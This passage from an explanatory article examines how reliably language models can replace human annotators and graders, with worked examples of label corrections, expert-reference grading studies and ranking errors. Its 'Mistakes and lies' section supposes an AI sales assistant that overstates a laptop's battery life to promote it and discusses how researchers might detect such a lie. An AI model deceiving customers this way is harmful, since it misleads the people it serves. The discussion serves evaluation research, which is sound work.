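*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced the test mentioned earlier for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model's labels and that annotator's labels match those of the remaining annotators.

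Suppose three people and a model label 100 posts. The test first compares the model with one person by how well each matches the other two people. The model matches them at least as well as she does on 85 posts, and she matches them at least as well as the model does on 88. These counts overlap because the two tie on most posts. The model is three percentage points behind, but it is much cheaper, so the test subtracts an allowance from her score. A significance test then checks whether the model beats her adjusted score. The procedure is repeated for each person, with a correction for multiple tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

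The model in this example doesn't significantly beat the first person with an allowance of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.09), but it does with an allowance of 0.2 (p < 0.001). The researchers choose the allowance, so the same labels can pass or fail depending on how much quality they are willing to give up for a lower cost.

The passes reported earlier, on nine of ten datasets, came from six models that were each prompted in up to four ways, so there were many chances to pass. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generally did better than open models such as Llama 3.1.

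The test also requires the same few people to label every item, but crowdsourced datasets such as HateXplain combine labels from hundreds of workers. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in about half of the setups tested.

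Baumann and colleagues compared the original test with their own error rates on five tasks. Models that did better on the test usually led to fewer wrong conclusions, but passing it didn't rule them out. The model in the example about Christians and Muslims could easily pass such a test, because it mislabels only a few more posts in one group than in the other.

### Correcting a rate with a sample of human labels

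If researchers only need an overall figure, such as the share of posts that are hateful, they can keep the model's labels and correct that figure. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes the standard method, prediction-powered inference. People label a small random sample, and researchers subtract the model's average on that sample from the human average. They then add the result to the model's average on the full set.

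Suppose a model flags 19% of 100,000 posts. On another 500 posts from the same source, people flag 29% and the model flags 18%. The corrected rate is

19% + (29% − 18%) = 30%

The uncertainty depends on how often the labels differ in each direction. Suppose the model misses 70 of the 145 sample posts that people flag and wrongly flags 15 others. These numbers fit the rates above and are similar to Llama's published error counts on HateXplain. The human-minus-model gap is then +1 on 70 posts, −1 on 15 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 85/500 − 0.11² = 0.158, so

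standard error = √(0.19 × 0.81 / 100,000 + 0.158 / 500) = 0.018

and the 95% margin is about 3.5 percentage points. Almost all of it comes from the 500 posts, so having the model label another million would hardly help.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 19.0% | 18.8–19.2% |
| 500 human labels only | 29.0% | 25.0–33.0% |
| Corrected | 30.0% | 26.5–33.5% |
| Corrected, with the best weight | 29.7% | 26.4–33.0% |

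The interval from the model's labels alone is very narrow but about ten points too low. The correction fixes this error and gives a slightly narrower interval than human labels alone. To get the same precision without the model, people would have to label about 650 posts instead of 500.

The simple correction can also make an estimate less precise than one from human labels alone. Nemo wrongly flagged about half of the posts that weren't hateful, and with its error rates the margin would be 4.7 points, compared with 4.0 without the correction. The method in the last row of the table avoids this problem by averaging the corrected estimate with the human one, giving the corrected estimate more weight when the model's labels follow the human labels more closely. With the first model, the best weight for the corrected estimate is about two thirds, and the result is as precise as about 730 human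 labels. With Nemo, the best weight would be about one third, and the gain would be equivalent to fewer than 80 extra human labels.

All of this assumes that the 500 posts are a random sample from the same source. If people label only the posts that are difficult for the model, the calculation will usually overestimate the gap unless it accounts for how they chose the posts.

The same correction works for a classifier's accuracy. In the earlier example of shared errors, a judge scored classifier A at 74% and classifier B at 95%, although their true accuracies were 90% and 85%. With a random sample of human labels, researchers would find that the judge scores A about 16 points too low and B about 10 points too high, and correcting both scores would put A ahead. They would have to measure the gap separately for each classifier, because the judge's errors affect them differently.

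Baumann and colleagues tested two more elaborate corrections designed for regressions. Combining human labels with uncorrected model labels produced false differences in 30–38% of cases. One of the corrections reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using only the human labels worked better on average. With 1,000 of them, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower than with any method that used model labels.

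In theory, a correction with the best weight should never be less precise than human labels alone, but researchers have to estimate that weight from the same small sample, which may partly explain these disappointing results. Baumann and colleagues also count a missed difference as an error even when the sample is too small to detect it, so a method that reports its uncertainty accurately scores badly.

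### The limit on saving human labels

For a judge that is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, Dorner and colleagues proved that no correction of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between two scores for each item, which show whether the system is right according to people and according to the judge. At best, the judge makes each human label worth

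1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so each human label is worth at most two.

Suppose a hate speech classifier and a judge each label 900 of 1,000 posts correctly. The judge is most useful if it never makes the same mistake as the classifier. It then catches all 100 of the classifier's errors, but its own 100 errors lead it to mark 100 correct labels as wrong, so only half of the errors it reports are real. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. Any shared errors would lower that value. In the example with classifiers A and B, where the judge was 80% accurate, a human label would be worth 1.2 for A and 1.01 for B.

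The researchers also measured the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the value of a human label on MMLU was often well below two. The value rose above two only when these judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below two.

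The proof requires that each item is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample of items, and that the correction is unbiased and doesn't use the content of the items to predict where the judge will fail. It also requires that the judge's agreement with the human scores is no higher than the accuracy of the system. With two labels, this agreement is the same as the judge's accuracy, so the limit applies directly to hate speech classifiers, but it doesn't apply to the example of estimating the share of hateful posts, where no system is being evaluated.

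A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system raises the maximum value of a human label from two to four. A judge can be this much better when the system is weak, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also helped in the experiments. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the value rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

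Much of the cost comes from having to measure the judge's error rates again for every system. In the example of 100,000 posts, the model flagged 75 of the 145 posts that people called hateful (52%) and 15 of the other 355 (4%). If researchers already knew that these rates were exactly right, they could find the share of hateful posts, θ, directly from the model's overall rate:

19% = 52% × θ + 4% × (1 − θ)

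This gives about 31%. Under a formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), knowing the model's error rates would make the combined data as precise as more than 60 times as many human labels. But small errors in the assumed rates can change the estimate substantially. If the model really flagged 7% of harmless posts instead of 4%, the correct answer would be about 27%, and extra model labels wouldn't reveal the mistake.

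As a compromise, Shen and colleagues estimate θ and the judge's two error rates together, but restrict each error rate to a plausible range based on the human-labelled sample. The ranges narrow as the number of human labels grows. Restricting the error rates makes the estimates vary less from sample to sample but can introduce a small bias, so Dorner and colleagues' limit for unbiased methods doesn't apply.

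The gains so far are modest. On Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments, Shen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge to estimate how often a much smaller classifier was wrong. Their method reduced the estimate's mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, by up to about 9% compared with existing corrections, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more human labels. The reduction reached about 23% when they grouped comments by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group. On a second dataset, which measured how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers, the reduction exceeded 30% when human labels were scarce.

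## Experiments on models that grade whether answers are true

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, often to measure how many are false. In the hate speech studies, some judges mislabelled many posts but still ranked classifiers in roughly the right order. Whether judges that misgrade many answers can also rank models roughly correctly depends on which of three grading tasks they perform.

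### Matching, truth and belief

MT-Bench, the chatbot test from the previous section, includes a question about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct answer is 3. Suppose a system replies that the triangle covers three square units.

A judge that has the reference answer "3" only needs to recognize whether the reply means the same thing. This matching takes some skill with language but hardly any geometry. A judge without the reference has to work out the area or find a mistake in the system's reasoning, so it needs the knowledge the question tests.

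Suppose the system replies that the area is 0. Both judges may correctly mark this as false, but neither verdict shows whether the system miscalculated or worked out the right area and then stated a different one. That requires a third task, determining what the system believes.

A judge can be excellent at matching and poor at the other two. Even a judge that matches perfectly will grade incorrectly if the reference is wrong. GPT-4 wrote the original reference for the triangle question, but it got a sign wrong and gave the area as 0. A judge that followed this reference would have marked the correct reply wrong.

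### Expert grades for 1,200 answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the same judges with and without reference answers. They worked with nine analysts at a financial services company, who wrote 160 business and finance questions and a reference answer for each. Each question took about an hour to write and check. One question was how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts for 2023. The answer is an expense of $7,875, with $4,875 of it not yet paid.

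The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. They corrected 15 of the 40 supplied references, including the one about the triangle, because they found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in each.

Six models each answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. Three people marked each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". They had the reference answer, and they marked an answer incorrect if any step was wrong. GPT-4o did best on the finance questions, with 68% correct, and Llama 3.3 70B did best on the MT-Bench questions, with 85%.

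Five of the six models served as judges. Each could reason before giving a verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five attempts. Judges graded answers with no reference, with their own answer to the question as the reference, or with the expert reference. The table gives the judges' kappa with the human majority, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

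| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own answer | Expert reference | Could not answer: no reference | Own answer | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

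Without a reference, most of the judges agreed moderately with people on questions they could answer and hardly at all on the others. Yi was weak on both. An expert reference helped every judge, especially on the questions the judge had failed. Across all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references (0.63) agreed with people more than GPT-4o did without them (0.47). A differently worded prompt gave similar results.

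GPT-4o's kappa with expert references was higher on the questions it failed (0.81) than on those it could answer (0.59), although its F1 was almost the same on both (0.84 and 0.86). The difference in kappa probably reflects the mix of answers, because most systems do well on easy questions, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

The same judges graded the same answers much better once they had the reference, so the main obstacle was their lack of knowledge, not the answers themselves. Difficulty may also have contributed, because the questions a judge gets wrong are likely to be harder in general, and answers to hard questions could be harder to grade.

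The judges still needed that knowledge when they had to pick the correct one of two answers. This test was easier than grading a single answer, because one answer was always right and the other wrong. On questions it had failed, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.30 without a reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference and 0.83 with the expert's. Phi-4's kappa without a reference was −0.08.

The judges were also more likely to accept an incorrect answer if they had written it themselves. This bias was largest when they had no reference answer or used their own answer as the reference. Expert references reduced this bias and the judges' other errors.

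The guidelines told the annotators to grade only against the reference and to treat it as correct even if they suspected a mistake, which limits what the high kappas show. The annotators and the judges with expert references were both matching answers to the same references. The judges without references had to decide what was true, but the researchers compared them with annotators who didn't have to. The experiment shows that references let models reproduce the experts' grading, but the grades can only be as accurate as the references.

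Expert checking probably made the references very good, though not perfect. One worked example in the paper gives 33.24% for a ratio that is 33.26%. The experts missed this error, which is harmless because the reference then rounds to 33%.

The experts also disagreed often, even though the questions were supposed to have clear answers. All three gave the same verdict, correct or incorrect, on only 54% of answers. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers for which neither verdict had a majority. In the public data for *No Free Labels*, for example, one expert accepted GPT-4o's answer to a follow-up question in a conversation about two kinds of pension plan, and the other two were not sure. The kappas therefore describe the judges' performance only on the clearer answers.

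### Wrong references and other people's references

Krumdick and colleagues also tried references less useful than the experts'. Some belonged to a different question, and others were expert references that people had edited to be wrong. The researchers also used GPT-4o answers that people had checked and found correct. The table gives kappas across the five judges on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

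| Reference | Judge could answer | Judge could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| From another question | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Wrong references lowered kappa from 0.56 to 0.22 on questions the judge could answer without a reference. When the judge couldn't answer the question, it was about as unreliable with a wrong reference as with none. Irrelevant references were less harmful to capable judges, presumably because these judges could detect that the references were unrelated to the question.

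Part of this damage came from judges following the prompt, which stated that the reference was always correct. A judge that did so would have rejected nearly every correct answer. GPT-4o sometimes overrode the reference. In one case, the edited reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, and GPT-4o pointed this out and accepted the correct answer. The researchers saw this several times with GPT-4o and never with the other judges. A strong judge may therefore offer some protection against a bad answer key, but the researchers don't report how often GPT-4o overrode the reference.

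The checked GPT-4o answers worked nearly as well as the experts' references, and the margins of error overlap. People may therefore be able to check references instead of writing them, which should save time. This only works for questions that some available model can answer, so an expert still has to answer the harder ones.

Model graders with references can save a lot of human work. People gave 2,880 grades for the finance answers of just six models, and a seventh model would need 480 more. The 160 references took roughly 160 hours to write and can be reused for any number of future models. With expert references, even the weakest model grader did better than the older automatic methods, which were measures of word overlap and reward models (models trained to predict which answers people prefer).

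### Short answers and official answer keys

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions (such as "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?"), many of which invite a popular misconception. They trained a version of GPT-3 to grade answers, using examples marked true or false. It agreed with human verdicts on 90–96% of answers from model families whose answers were not in its training data. But that data included true and false answers to the same 817 questions, so this accuracy doesn't show that the model could grade answers to new questions.

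Newer benchmarks often put the reference answer in the judge's prompt instead. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5 to grade answers to 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam. GPT-5 was given the official answer and checked only whether the system's final answer was equivalent, as 0.5 is to ½. Reasoning was not graded, so a lucky guess counted as correct, whereas Krumdick and colleagues' experts would have rejected the same answer if one step was wrong.

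For 227 of the problems, the answer is a whole number, so simple rules can often grade them without a model. The rules extracted a final answer from 70,431 of 95,072 attempts, and GPT-5's grades matched theirs on 99.31% of those. In 351 of the 483 disagreements, GPT-5 marked the answer correct and the rules marked it wrong. Most of the disagreements seem to come from errors in the rules, which sometimes picked out a number from the middle of a long solution. When the system had clearly marked its answer or had written only the answer, GPT-5 and the rules disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 attempts.

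This is very good evidence that GPT-5 can match short answers, but not that it can solve the problems or recognize a false claim without help. The comparison also leaves out the answers that most need a model to grade them. The rules found no answer in about a quarter of the attempts, and they don't cover the other 112 problems, most of which have fractions or algebraic expressions as answers. The 99.31% doesn't measure how accurately GPT-5 grades those, though it may well grade them accurately too.

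### Legal answers

A legal answer is harder to grade because it contains an argument as well as a conclusion, and a reference can't list every acceptable argument. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge model on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. Two of the researchers also graded the answers independently, with access to the official answer and the relevant legal documents, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.88.

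The judge agreed with the human verdicts on 88.3% of the answers. Its kappa, calculated from the published percentages, is 0.74, lower than the agreement between the two people but much higher than any figure for hate speech in Piot and colleagues' study. Nearly all its errors were mistaken rejections. It rejected 10.8% of all the answers although people had accepted them, and accepted 0.9% that people had rejected. The answers it mistakenly rejected were typically factually consistent but lacked detail. These errors look more like the result of a high standard of completeness than of gaps in legal knowledge, and a clearer instruction might correct some of them.

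In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's grades diverged substantially from those of human examiners. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, while the examiners expected more than 90%. The divergence in grading is a reason not to use a model as the only examiner. It doesn't alone show whether the judge lacked legal knowledge or weighed the parts of an answer differently from the committee. A reference would help mainly if the judge lacked knowledge.

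Human examiners can also disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the law. One examiner considered this omission fatal, while another thought the reasoning covered the section implicitly. Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro each gave the answer 5.5 points, and Gemini gave it 6.

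The models' average is close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a score near that. The models also agreed with each other far more than the examiners did, but as with hate speech, agreement doesn't make them right. This example covers a single answer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Some benchmarks give the judge more information. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, gives each judge the case, a reference solution and the essay. It also has the judges mark three control texts for every case: the reference solution, the solution to another case, and a repetition of the facts. A judge that gave all three similar marks could not be relied on to tell a good answer from a bad one.

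However, the controls can't test the hardest part of grading. The judge should give credit for departing from the reference solution only if the departure is legally sound. The judge can grade most of the essay by comparing two texts, but assessing a departure requires legal knowledge. It is therefore most likely to misgrade arguments that are original and correct.

Another option is to supply a source document instead of a reference answer. The judge in *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) effectively writes its own reference by extracting from the source the claims needed to answer the question, then checks whether the answer contains them. This requires less knowledge than grading from memory, but if the judge misses an important exception in the source, it will pass an answer that misses it too.

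### Ranking systems and measuring how often they are wrong

A judge must be much more accurate to support the claim "system A states falsehoods in 3% of its answers" than to support "system A is more truthful than system B". In the statute-law results, for example, people accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. A developer who relied on the judge would have reported that 37.9% of the answers were wrong instead of 28%.

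In terms of error rates, that judge rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8 of 72) and accepted 3.2% of the incorrect ones (0.9 of 28). Suppose it now grades system A, which is wrong in 3% of its answers, and system B, which is wrong in 6%. The share of A's answers that it marks as false is

0.03 × 0.968 + 0.97 × 0.15 = 17.5%

Most of the answers counted as false are actually correct. For B, the same calculation gives 19.9%. Both figures are far too high, but A still ranks ahead of B because the judge wrongly marks correct answers as false at the same rate for both systems.

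Shen and colleagues observe that most evaluations treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them only with rules of thumb. As the previous section showed, correcting the resulting figures requires knowing the judge's error rates precisely. The same 17.5% implies that A is wrong 4.2% of the time if the judge rejects 14% of correct answers, but only 1.8% of the time if it rejects 16%.

People would have to grade about 4,900 correct answers to measure the 15% to within one percentage point, but only about 1,100 of A's answers to measure its 3% directly with the same precision. Measuring the judge's errors first is worthwhile only if the results hold for many systems, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that they do.

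Small validation studies can't support a claim about a low rate of falsehoods either. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tested eight systems on questions about the EU AI Act, a human reviewer agreed with the judge in all 50 cases sampled. This is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 7%. That much uncertainty may be acceptable when comparing systems that perform very differently, but it is too much to establish that one of them is wrong 3% of the time.

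Ranking two systems requires less, but the judge must still be about equally reliable on both. If A is the more knowledgeable system, it will give more correct answers that the judge can't recognize. The table shows what happens if the judge rejects 18% of A's correct answers instead of 15%.

| Share of answers marked false | A (3% false) | B (6% false) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rejects 15% of correct answers from both | 17.5% | 19.9% |
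| Judge rejects 18% from A and 15% from B | 20.4% | 19.9% |

A gap of three percentage points is enough to put the worse system ahead. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that such gaps are possible, because the judges were much less reliable on questions they couldn't answer. The judges also tended to accept their own wrong answers, which could change the order if the judge, or a closely related model, were one of the systems being ranked.

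Comparisons between strong systems are particularly vulnerable to a judge's errors on questions it cannot answer. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the judge can answer 140 of them. Two strong systems, A and B, may do equally well on those 140, so A's whole lead comes from the other 60. Without references, the ranking then depends on verdicts like those with kappas between 0.03 and 0.18 in the table above. The same judge might easily separate both systems from a much weaker one, since a weak system also fails questions that the judge can answer.

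Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement but didn't report how their judges would have ranked the six models. Their data are public, so someone could run the judges again and compare the rankings with and without references. Six models give only 15 pairs, but the models' scores on the finance questions range from 35% to 68% correct by the experts' grading, so the test would include both close and easy comparisons.

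### Mistakes and lies

None of these experiments tests whether a system believes what it says. Suppose a company tells an AI sales assistant to promote a laptop, and the assistant claims that the battery lasts ten hours when it lasts six. A judge with the specifications can mark this as false. A researcher could test whether the assistant "knew" better by asking the same model about the battery without the sales instructions. If the answer is then six hours, the sales claim looks like a lie.

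A judge in such a test only compares two statements by the same model. This requires no knowledge of the laptop, so the judge could be reliable even if it were poor at judging truth. It is harder to establish whether the answer without sales instructions reveals a belief, because the model may have no stable answer or may be guessing both times.

Researchers can try to measure how sure a model is from its stated confidence or from how consistently it answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 such methods on five models. They wrote 539 questions in three versions. The first had one right answer, the second accepted any of several, and the third left out information needed to answer. GPT-5 graded responses to the first two versions against reference answers, and for the third it checked whether the model had asked for clarification.

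The researchers scored each method by how well its confidence estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The best method scored 0.64 on questions with one right answer but 0.39 on those with several. The models' stated confidence scored 0.61 on the first kind of question and 0.26 on the second.

The drop makes sense for methods that rely on consistency. A model asked to name a desert animal may say "camel" once and "scorpion" the next time, which makes it seem unsure even though it may know that both are correct. Inconsistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know something. A researcher also needs better evidence than a judge's verdict that a statement is false before calling it a lie.

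### How far the comparison with hate speech goes

The biggest difference is that a judge with a reference is useful for grading answers to questions but not for hate speech detection. A system can phrase an answer in many ways, so researchers still need a judge to check whether it matches the reference. A hate speech classifier returns one of two labels, which they can compare directly with the human label. The excellent results in matching answers therefore have no equivalent in hate speech detection, and they don't suggest that models would be good at labelling posts.

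The closer parallel is grading without a reference, where the judge has to supply the standard itself. Under that condition, the most accurate judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study had overall kappas of 0.42 and 0.47, somewhat better than Nemo's kappa of about 0.3 on hate speech. But their errors were concentrated on the questions they couldn't answer. The artificial classifiers in the hate speech experiment were easy to rank because their errors fell at random. There is little reason to expect real systems to make random errors on hard questions, so the hate speech experiment is weak evidence that a judge without references can rank systems by truthfulness.

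Researchers can also check factual answers without relying on annotators' judgments. In Piot and colleagues' study, a classifier can't be more correct than the human majority, because the majority defines the correct label. On factual questions, the majority can be wrong, and TruthfulQA uses such questions. A model that disagrees with people may have found their mistake, as GPT-4o did with the swapped definitions. Researchers can settle such a disagreement with a calculation or a source, which they can't do for the hostel-and-bikes post.

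That favours model graders, and the existing tests may understate what they can do. Krumdick and colleagues let the human experts consult outside sources, but the model judges had only the text in their prompts, and all of them date from 2024. A newer model with a search engine and a calculator could answer many of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and their results suggest it would also grade those answers better. But the systems it grades will have improved too, and developers will write harder questions to distinguish between those systems.

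An outside standard doesn't help if the judge never checks answers against it. If a judge and a system learned the same false claim from similar training data, they will agree on it, and earlier sections showed that models often make the same mistakes. Hate speech judges can share a system's errors too, but people who read the posts may notice a label that looks wrong. A false claim about an accounting rule looks plausible to most readers, so it can go unnoticed until someone who knows the rule checks it.

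Factual questions don't always have one right answer either. Goloburda and colleagues needed human checks to make sure that their questions had exactly one, and rejected those they couldn't convert. The finance experts and the Thai examiners disagreed among themselves even though they were grading answers to exam-style questions. Summaries, advice and explanations leave more room for interpretation. Deciding whether they are true can mean judging emphasis or missing context, which is difficult in much the same way as deciding whether an insinuation is hateful.
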